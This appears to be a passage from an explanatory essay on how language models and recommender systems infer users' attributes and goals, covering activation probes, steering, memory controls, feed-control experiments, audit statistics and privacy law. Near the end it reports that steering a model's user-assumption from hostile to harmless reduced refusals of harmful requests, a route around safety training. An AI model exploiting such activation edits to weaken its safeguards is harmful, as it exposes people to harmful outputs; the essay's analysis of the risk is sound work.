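This is called *steering*. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1, 2), instead of the thousands in a real one. If the weights are (1, −0.5) for "older" and (−0.5, 1) for "younger", and b is zero, the scores are 0 and 1.5, and the probe gives "older" a probability of 18%. Steering with N = 2 changes the activation to (3, 1), so the scores become 2.5 and −0.5, and the probability of "older" rises to 95%.

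Adding the probe's own weights is bound to change the probe's reading, so the rise proves nothing unless the model's answers change too.

The dashboard displayed the four readings beside the chat, updated them during the conversation, and let people change them. Chen and colleagues had 19 people use the chatbot without the dashboard, with a read-only version, and with the full version. Participants liked seeing the readings and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. The chatbot gave longer and more detailed answers to users it classified as men than to those it classified as women. The study is good evidence that such a display can work, but its sample is too small to be strong evidence of how most people would respond to it.

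### What the probe learned to read

When a language model writes the training conversations, it tends to convey a user's gender through stereotypes, so a probe trained on them can't distinguish what users have said about themselves from what their hobbies suggest. To separate the two, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on short introductions that either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information, then applied the probes to 14,000 conversations built from templates.

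The probes reached 100% accuracy on the introductions, which isn't surprising because the introductions contained the answer. Later in the conversations, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Sometimes the stereotype outweighed what the user had said. When users stated their gender and then talked about interests associated with another one, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For some groups, Gemma's probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Because this happens inside the model, a rule in the surrounding software that gives stated attributes precedence over inferred ones can't prevent it.

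Some of these readings may be probe errors. In neutral conversations where users had given no age, the age readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and several of Gemma's other readings became more random as the conversations went on.

A newer study, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that probes trained on tidy examples work poorly on real conversations. It compared probes trained on prompts that began with a plain cue, such as "I don't have much money", with probes trained on chats, many of them real, that were labelled with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The table gives F1 scores averaged over all the categories, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.34.

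| Model | Cue-trained, tested on cues | Cue-trained, tested on chats | Chat-trained, tested on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The comparison favours the chat-trained probes, since they were tested on chats from the same collection as their training data, with the same kind of label. Even so, a developer who saw only the 0.99 would badly overestimate how well a dashboard would work in real use.

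### Two ways for a reading to be wrong

If a dashboard shows "woman" to a man, either the model represents him as a woman or the probe has misread the model's internal states. In the first case the display is working and he has learned something useful, but in the second he will be correcting a mistake the model didn't make.

To tell these apart, researchers need to know what gender the model has assumed, and they can't learn that from the user's real gender. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, use what they call a *revealed belief*. They add a follow-up request that the model can answer only by assuming a gender, such as a question about what to wear to a friend's wedding. Another language model then judges which assumption the answer reflects.

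They then trained a *decoder*, a second language model that takes the first one's activations and answers plain questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Its training examples covered 80 attributes, some held back for testing. On real conversations from PRISM, a public collection, the decoder matched the users' reported gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the users' real genders. The decoder therefore seems to detect the model's belief and not just the user's gender. It was still wrong about that belief in about a quarter of these conversations, even though Choi and colleagues had already discarded the ones in which the model's assumption varied between follow-ups.

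The follow-up request meant to reveal a model's belief about its user can create that belief. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user in the third person, the character was almost always female. Only two requests worked well, one for an imaginary Wikipedia fact box and one for an imaginary obituary. The researchers found no request that worked on these conversations for attributes other than gender, or for the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, so they had to use users' self-reports instead.

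Asking the larger model directly also revealed less than decoding its internal states. The decoder identified users' reported gender correctly 47% of the time, compared with 26% or 6% for direct questions, depending on the format.

### From "is over 60" to "wants reassurance"

Most of this work is about users' attributes, but an assistant's answer may depend more on the user's goal. Suppose a man asks whether his headaches could mean a brain tumour. A model that assumes he wants reassurance may play down a symptom that it would stress if it assumed he wanted the facts.

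A reading of the user's age can be checked in two ways. His date of birth shows whether the model is right, and asking it which vaccinations he is due would probably reveal what age it has assumed. It is harder to check a reading of whether he wanted reassurance. Only he can say, and he may not be sure. He may also have wanted comfort in his first message and a plain answer by his third. The model's assumption is also harder to infer from its replies, because a soothing reply may only reflect the fact that most headaches are harmless. A tester would have to keep the symptoms the same, vary how he asks, and see whether the medical content changes. Asking him afterwards which he had wanted would help show whether the model's assumption was right.

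The closest published test, by Holmov and colleagues, covers 13 attributes, including whether a user is seeking the truth, confirmation or help with persuasion. Age isn't one of them, so the results don't show whether a user's age is easier to decode than their goal.

Their method trains the reading and the steering together. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about a user after a conversation, varying the wording and the order of the options, and average the answers. A set of weights A compresses the activation h from that conversation to 128 numbers, v = A × h. A second set, B, adds them to a copy of the model that sees the question but not the conversation:

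h′ = h(copy) + B × v

Training adjusts A and B until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The copy receives no other information about the user, so whatever it gets right about them must come from those 128 numbers.

On average, steering changed the model's answer 73% of the time for attributes about intentions, attitudes and mood, and 63% of the time for demographic ones. This is mildly encouraging for reading users' goals. But the questions have no "none of these" option, so the model has to class someone who wants a pasta recipe as seeking truth, confirmation or persuasion. The labels also come from the model's own answers rather than from asking users what they wanted.

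The steering directions for four of the attributes (trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, style of interaction, and harmless or hostile intent) were nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A dashboard with a separate bar for each would mostly show the same reading four times. It might also show a user who merely doubts the answers as hostile.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) extends the decoder approach by first translating activations into a set of readable concepts, from which a decoder then answers questions. It used 78 attributes of the same kind for training and held out gender and age for testing. None of these studies tried to decode a particular goal, such as wanting to read Italian by next summer.

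### Reading without a list of attributes

Probes find only what someone has trained them to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a method in July that doesn't need a list. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))

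J records how, on average over a thousand prompts, a small change to the activation at one stage of the calculation affects the final stage. The norm function rescales the result, and W_U converts it into a score for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words roughly describe the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was given code with a bug, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. After the model was trained as an assistant, the lens showed words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety while the model was still reading the user's message. The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. According to Anthropic, these patterns help cause the model's answers, and once "France" is active, the model can go on to recall the country's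 capital, currency or continent.

The lens could help identify the goals a model attributes to its user, since nobody has to guess in advance which goals to look for. The study wasn't about how models represent users, however. The basic version of the lens can show only single words or fragments, so it couldn't show "wants a second opinion before surgery" as a phrase. A word like "worried" might describe the user, a character in the user's story or the assistant's own reaction. When the patterns the lens detects were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, so the lens may not reveal when the model adapts its tone to the user automatically.

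### Information present and information used

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses. For example, a person's spelling may give away their age, and a probe may pick this up from traces of the spelling in the activations, even though the model would have given anyone the same pasta recipe. In a speech model examined in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%. A high score shows only that the information is available, so the difference doesn't mean that the model relies more on the speaker's identity. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines the difference between available and used information in models instructed to give false answers.

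The standard reply is to change the information and see whether the model's output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains the reasoning with a model trained on written records of a board game. A probe can read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. Researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different position, but left the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted moves that were legal in the edited position, which is hard to explain unless it was using the position.

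Steering can change a model's assumptions about its user. In Holmov and colleagues' experiment on Llama, steering with the compressed numbers switched the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the ordinary activations and 13% for a push of the same size in a random direction. Steering could also change a story's protagonist or a film recommendation in free writing. The evidence is weaker on Qwen, where steering switched the answer 51% of the time, compared with 27% for random pushes.

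A result from Choi and colleagues supports the objection. One of their decoders used activations from a single middle layer of the model and read attributes about as well as another that used every layer. When they edited the activations until each decoder output a new attribute, the model's behaviour changed to match with the all-layer decoder but changed much less with the single-layer one. A dashboard built on the single-layer decoder would have shown people plausible readings, but its controls would have changed the display while barely affecting the model's answers.

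Intervention experiments have limits of their own:

- The pushes can be very large. The strengths that Holmov and colleagues tried on Llama ranged up to nearly twice the average size of the activation itself. A model that responds to such a push needn't be relying on the much smaller differences found in ordinary conversations.
- Steering spills over. When they changed one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average, so a change in behaviour may come from something other than the intended attribute.
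- Too strong a push breaks the output. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the model eventually wrote nothing but the name of the group.

Most of these experiments also replace one assumption with another, but a user would often want to know what the answer would have been without any assumption. That comparison is the test for causal faithfulness, and steering has worked worst at removing assumptions. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards the group the user had named, that group became the model's most likely guess in more than 77% of conversations. When they steered towards "no information", the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. With this method, a correction like "I'm a man" is therefore much easier to carry out than "stop guessing my gender".

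### Why users don't see these readings

The displays in ChatGPT and Instagram show users stored text and sources, not readings of activations. Choi and colleagues say only that their work could support tools that display a model's assumptions. The closest public tool is probably Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can view Jacobian lens results for open models, though it is built for people studying the models.

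Outsiders can't build such a display for ChatGPT or Claude, because reading activations requires access to the running model, which the companies don't share. Practising on an open model helps only a little. Holmov and colleagues tried transferring readings of the user from one model to another, using conversations for which the two models had different pictures of the user. The second model's probe matched the first model's reading 53 to 54% of the time, against 30% by chance. Companies have this access to their own models, but they would have to retrain and recheck the probes for each new model.

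A linear probe adds very little computation, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this efficiency as central to proposals for using probes to detect misuse. A decoder needs more computation. The one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama started as a copy of that model and took eight high-end processors to train, and a product that used it would have to run it alongside every chat to be read. Cost may rule out decoders for a free service, but it doesn't explain the absence of simple probes.

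Error rates are a bigger obstacle. If a dashboard shows four readings that are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 34% of screens will contain at least one mistake. Accuracy on real conversations is well below 90%. People would also need to understand that "78% male" is the probe's estimate of the model's guess.

The attributes are also sensitive. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, points out that people may not want a model to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs. A dashboard turns a temporary pattern of numbers into a label such as "low income", which a company could store. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could use their method to profile people. A company could reduce the risk by computing a reading only when the user asks for it and deleting it afterwards.

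Designers would also have to decide which readings users may edit. When Holmov and colleagues changed a model's assumption about the user from hostile to harmless, the model refused fewer harmful requests, so letting users edit that assumption would give them a way around the model's safety training.

Displaying goals would avoid some of this. Few people would mind a colleague seeing "wants a short answer" or "seems to want reassurance", and either would do more to explain an answer than the user's income bracket would. But researchers have concentrated on demographic attributes, partly because they have labels to check those inferences against.

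## Correcting an inferred goal and checking that the correction works

ChatGPT's memory summary describes Leila as recovering from a sprained ankle. The ankle was her son's, so she wants to correct the mistake. Products offer five operations for this, often under similar names:

- *Editing* changes the wording of the entry, for example to "Leila's son sprained his ankle".
- *Suppressing* tells the product not to use or mention an inference, but leaves the evidence for it in place.
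- *Deleting the entry* removes it from the profile but not the chat or videos it came from.
- *Deleting the source* removes that chat or those videos.
- *Switching inference off* stops the product from drawing new conclusions.

Editing suits Leila, because ChatGPT recorded the injury correctly but attributed it to the wrong person. The man who has given up gambling needs suppression, which makes the app disregard his taps on betting clips. He did tap on them, so there is nothing false to edit. Someone who doesn't want the company to have the information at all needs to delete the source. Switching inference off suits people who would rather state all their goals themselves, though they lose the useful guesses too.

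A button's label often doesn't make clear which operation the button performs. On Instagram, "removing" an interest actually suppresses it. Meta keeps a record of the removal, and Guo and colleagues explain that later inference can't overwrite that record.

### What ChatGPT's controls remove

OpenAI documents its memory controls in some detail, but which controls a person sees depends on their plan and region. The table shows what each control would do with information about the ankle.

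| What Leila does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the summary or a saved memory | The remembered fact | The original chat |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the injury less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions of the injury in past chats |
| Deletes the chat | The conversation goes | Any separate saved memory made from it |
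| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and Memory stops | Past chats |

Deleting a memory therefore leaves the chat it came from, and OpenAI has warned users since it announced the memory feature that deleting a chat doesn't erase its memories. To remove a fact completely, Leila would have to delete it everywhere it's stored, including archived chats and the files in her Library. Disconnecting Gmail would stop ChatGPT from reading her email, but it wouldn't delete past conversations that had used an email. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

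Keeping these controls separate is useful because Leila may want to save a chat with useful advice about sprains and delete only the conclusion that ChatGPT drew from it. But many people who delete a chat probably assume that everything ChatGPT learned from it is deleted too. It would help if the delete button listed the other places where the same fact appears and offered to clear them.

"Don't mention this again" is also ambiguous, because an assistant could stop mentioning the ankle and still fill Leila's week with rest days. That would be worse than before, because the inference would still shape her plan but she would no longer see the sentence that revealed it. OpenAI also lets people tell ChatGPT not to *use* a piece of information, which is safer for someone who wants different answers.

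### Why a deleted inference comes back

Deleting an entry doesn't stop the process that produced it. ChatGPT rereads past chats in the background, so if Leila deletes the ankle entry but keeps the chat in which she asked how long a sprain takes to heal, ChatGPT can infer the same thing again. If each update had a 20% chance of restoring the entry, the chance of it returning at least once in ten updates would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. OpenAI similarly warns that when people turn Memory off and later turn it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

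The same thing could happen in a feed. Ruth's "marathon training" entry is based on six videos, and Meta's system requires at least three for an entry. If Meta only deleted the entry, the system would infer it again from the same videos at the next update. To prevent this by removing videos as sources, Ruth would have to remove at least four.

A more reliable method is to record her refusal and check new inferences against it, as Meta does. But the product then has to store what it should leave out, and a note that a man refuses betting clips reveals almost as much about him as a note that he watches them. If he mainly cares about what appears in his feed, the record is probably worth keeping. If he doesn't want the company to know about his gambling at all, he would also need to delete the sources, and accept that new behaviour could lead the product to infer it again.

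Even when a system records that a user rejected an inference, the same inference can return under another name. For example, "poker champions" appeared on the list of a man who had removed "betting".

In a chat, a written correction may last longer than a deletion. If Leila replies that her son sprained his ankle, ChatGPT can use her message as evidence at the next update. If she just deletes the entry, only her ambiguous question remains. Similarly, if Sam deletes his coding agent's note "Sam prefers to skip the tests", the agent may write it again the next time he is in a hurry. If he adds a line to the instruction file requiring the tests, that line will still be there.

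### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the best-known independent test of such controls, an experiment on YouTube by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos.

Every volunteer saw the same button, but the signal it sent to YouTube depended on the volunteer's group, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. The signal was a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a removal from the watch history. In a control group, the button did nothing. This design avoided comparing people who choose "Dislike" for themselves with people who choose "Not interested", who may differ from each other.

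Mozilla's *Quantitative study* measured the *bad recommendation rate*, which is how often YouTube recommended videos similar to one the person had rejected. The extension collected about 568 million recommendations, too many to check by hand, so the researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos and used a machine-learning model to judge similarity on a larger scale. The table combines the reductions Mozilla reported with the underlying rates given by Tubefilter (2022).

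| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Tubefilter describes the rates as shares of participants, but Mozilla defines them in terms of recommendations. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the buttons than for estimating how many people had a problem.

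MIT Technology Review (2022) pointed out that the buttons that worked best let people tell YouTube what to do rather than express a feeling. The five operations help explain why. Removing a video from the watch history deletes a source, and muting a channel is a suppression with a clear scope. After a dislike, YouTube has to guess which other videos the person objects to. Some of the "bad" recommendations may have been welcome, since a person who rejects one football video may be happy to see a similar one.

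The experiment can't show whether YouTube was putting watch time ahead of satisfaction, as Mozilla suspected, or interpreting ambiguous clicks cautiously. Caution alone doesn't explain why videos from muted channels could still appear, because muting a channel is a clear signal. The volunteers may not have been typical users, since they had chosen to install a tool for reporting videos they regretted, and YouTube may have changed its controls after the experiment.

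### A newer test on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used software-controlled accounts on TikTok's mobile app to test how well people can get rid of a topic and whether it returns if they start watching it again.

Researchers first set up accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. By the end of the 200, the cooking and betting accounts had each received 89 videos on their topic, and the fitness account 76. Accounts that skipped everything received 17 videos on cooking, three on fitness and three on betting.

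The researchers then cloned each trained account. They had recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok about what the account watched in the main feed, and they sent the same messages from new accounts. When they checked this method with cooking videos, four clones received about as many of these videos as the original. Cloning makes it possible to compare two accounts that have the same history but behave differently afterwards.

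An initial experiment on cooking compared three ways of behaving over the next 200 videos, with two accounts for each:

| Behaviour | Share of cooking videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Using TikTok's "Not Interested" button only nine or ten times per account reduced cooking videos to about the level in a feed that had never been personalised. Mozilla found a much weaker effect for a button of the same name, but the two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that TikTok's works better. TikTok's button is hard to find because people have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

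The researchers then ran the main experiment five times for each topic. In the last stage, half of the accounts that had been rejecting the topic started watching it again, while their clones continued as before. The researchers counted the topic as having returned if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of it than its clone did.

| Topic | Runs where "Not Interested" beat skipping | Runs where the topic returned after skipping | Runs where it returned after "Not Interested" |
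|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a return is a fault depends on what the person wanted. Someone who used to skip cooking videos and now watches them may have changed their mind, and a feed that never adjusted would be annoying. But for the gambler, who expected to tap on betting clips again, even one return in five runs is a failure. With only five runs per topic, the lower count for betting could easily be due to chance.

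No account in the study pressed "Not Interested" for a while and then just scrolled past everything, so the study doesn't show how long a rejection lasts by itself. The accounts also never took up a new interest, and they rejected their topic more consistently than most people would. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a measurable reduction may still fall short of what users expect, which could explain why some TikTok users say the button does nothing.

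### Controls that satisfy people without working

People often can't tell whether a control works, so asking them can't replace testing it, even though asking would be much easier. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people an experimental social media feed and compared working controls with ones that behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random.

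A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider. A fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale in the 2018 study, but the largest difference between any two groups in the 2025 study was about 0.13 points on the same scale.

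Part of the reason is that only 28% of the people given the fake slider used it. Those who did were more likely to feel in control, with the estimated probability rising from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. Having a slider on the screen made no clear difference by itself. Most of the feeds weren't participants' own, which may have made them care less. But a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds, found a similarly small effect.

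Satisfaction is weak evidence that a correction has changed anything, even when the placebo effect is small. In this experiment, the fake slider didn't raise satisfaction much, unlike fake controls in 2018, but the working slider hardly raised it either. A company that compared satisfaction scores couldn't have told which slider worked.

This weakens the case for several of the interfaces that people have rated highly. The 19 Letterboxd users in the test by Carroll and colleagues felt more in control when they could type requests, but some of that feeling could have come from having a text box. The system also recommended fewer films people had already seen, which is better evidence for it because the recommendations themselves changed. Satisfaction still matters, since a control that works but makes people unhappy isn't a good one, but evaluations should measure it alongside what the system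 does.

### How to audit a correction

An audit has to compare accounts that received a correction with similar accounts that didn't. It could go like this:

1. **Choose the outcome in advance.** For the gambler's app, this might be the share of betting videos in the next 200 recommendations. The auditors decide what counts as a betting video before they see any results, and whoever labels the videos shouldn't know which accounts had the correction.
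2. **Create matched accounts.** Each gets the same viewing history, on the same kind of device and in the same place. Cloning is a good way to do this.
3. **Check that they match.** If one group already receives more betting videos, the auditors should find out before the correction.
4. **Assign the correction at random.** Half the accounts remove "betting". The others make an unrelated edit of similar length, so that the act of opening the settings can't explain a difference. AdFisher's experiments on Google's ads also relied on random assignment.
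5. **Measure both groups at the same time and in the same way.** News or a big football match can change how much betting content everyone sees.
6. **Check again later.** The auditors repeat the measurement after a week and after a month.

The fifth step is harder than it sounds because measuring a feed can alter it. Scrolling past 200 videos counts as a signal that the user isn't interested in them. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this when they checked their clones by requesting the next 200 videos directly from TikTok's servers, without reporting whether the account had watched them. Auditors who can't do that should at least make every account behave identically.

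The later check needs two versions. Keeping the edited accounts' behaviour neutral shows whether the topic returns by itself. Having some of them watch betting clips again shows whether new behaviour overrides the refusal. When Meta tested its suppression, it tracked rejected interests for 28 days.

The same procedure would work for ChatGPT. Auditors could give every account the chat about the sprain, wait until the ankle appeared in its memory, and randomly assign each account to one of the five operations or to none. They would then ask for an exercise plan and count the rest days. Searching the answers for the word "ankle" would miss an assistant that had stopped mentioning the injury but still planned around it.

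### A worked example

Suppose auditors create 200 accounts with the same history of watching betting clips. They remove "betting" from 100 randomly chosen accounts and leave the other 100 as a control group. Each account then receives 200 videos.

| | Control group | Edited group |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Videos in total | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Betting videos | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of the feed | 10% | 6% |
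| Average betting videos per account | 20 | 12 |

The edit reduced the share of betting videos from 10% to 6%, a fall of 4 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. The auditors should report both figures, because a fall from 1% to 0.6% is also 40% but would matter much less. They should also report that the average edited account still received 12 betting videos, which the gambler probably wouldn't count as removing them.

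A third group of accounts that had never watched betting videos would help to interpret this result. If 2% of the videos in their feeds were about betting, the original history had added 8 percentage points to the control group's feeds, and the edit removed half of that.

It is tempting to treat the experiment as 40,000 separate results, one per video. On that basis, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

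√(0.10 × 0.90/20,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/20,000) ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 points

That gives a 95% range of about 3.5 to 4.5 points. But the videos in one feed aren't independent. An account that happens to get stuck on betting early may receive a hundred betting videos as a result, and counting each as separate evidence would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The auditors also assigned the edit to accounts, not videos. For both reasons, the account is the unit of analysis, and each account contributes one result, its percentage of betting videos.

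Suppose those percentages have a standard deviation of 8 points in each group. The standard error is then:

√(8²/100 + 8²/100) ≈ 1.13 points

The 95% range is now about 1.8 to 6.2 points, four times as wide as before. The edit still clearly worked, but the relative fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 56%.

With fewer accounts, the choice of unit could change the conclusion. If each group had only ten accounts and the percentages stayed the same, counting videos would give a range of 2.3 to 5.7 points, which looks convincing. Counting accounts would give a range of about −3.5 to 11.5 points, so the edit might have had no effect.

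Statisticians describe the loss of information with a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of videos per account, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the videos within an account are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than videos from different accounts, and 1 means they are identical. In this example ρ is about 0.083, so the design effect is about 17.5, and the 20,000 videos in each group give as much information as about 1,140 independent ones. Showing each account 400 videos instead of 200 would raise that number to about 1,170, while doubling the number of accounts would raise it to about 2,280. An auditor with limited time should therefore create more accounts before collecting longer feeds.

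In the TikTok study, Kaplan and colleagues pooled the videos from two accounts and tested them as 400 separate observations, and in the last stage they compared single accounts. The result of any one run is therefore less certain than its 99% confidence level suggests. The pattern across runs is better evidence, because each run used new accounts. Topics returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested".

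### What the law lets people see and change

Several laws give people some access to what a company has inferred about them. The main European ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. California has the Consumer Privacy Act.

| Law | What it obliges a company to show | What it obliges a company to change |
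|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of a person's data on request, with the purposes it serves and, if it came from elsewhere, its source | Nothing |
| GDPR, Article 16 | Nothing | Inaccurate data on request, and incomplete data where its purpose requires |
| DSA, Article 27 | The main factors behind its recommendations and any options for influencing them | If it offers several options, it must let users switch easily at any time |
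| DSA, Article 38 | Nothing | The largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | The inferences in a person's profile on request | Inaccurate information on request |

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the European Court of Justice has held that this includes opinions and assessments. The definition therefore covers an entry such as "recovering from a sprained ankle", even though ChatGPT inferred it. Article 15 is also useful to researchers. The 80 people in the study by Dash and colleagues used it to obtain their ChatGPT histories.

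Article 16 works best for facts. Leila can show that she didn't sprain her ankle. It is harder to say whether "interested in betting" is inaccurate for the gambler, because a company could reply that the label accurately describes what he watched. He may do better to argue that the entry is incomplete, since the article lets people add a statement of their own. In his, he could say that he has given up gambling.

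Article 15 also requires a company to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in a February 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but the court said it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a test of causal faithfulness. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which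 decides what the person may see.

This right applies mainly to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Choosing a pottery video for Ruth almost certainly doesn't qualify. Repeatedly showing betting clips to a man with a gambling problem might, but he would have to argue that it does.

Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA apply to recommenders whatever the stakes. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms which criteria matter most and why. The explanation can be the same for everybody, so Ruth could read it and still not know what Instagram has inferred about her. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must let people choose recommendations that don't draw on a profile of them. This comes close to a right to switch inference off, but the platform doesn't have to delete the profile, and the gambler can't use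 the option to remove only betting. Both articles were written for recommender systems on online platforms, so they don't obviously cover a chat assistant's memory.

California's law is unusually explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose these inferences on request even if it generated them internally, though it needn't reveal trade secrets such as the algorithm behind them. People can also ask the company to correct inaccurate inferences. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information the company collected from the person, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to delete its own inferences.

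A person in Europe or California can therefore often find out whether a company has corrected an entry, by asking for the data again. None of these provisions requires the company to show that the correction changed its recommendations.
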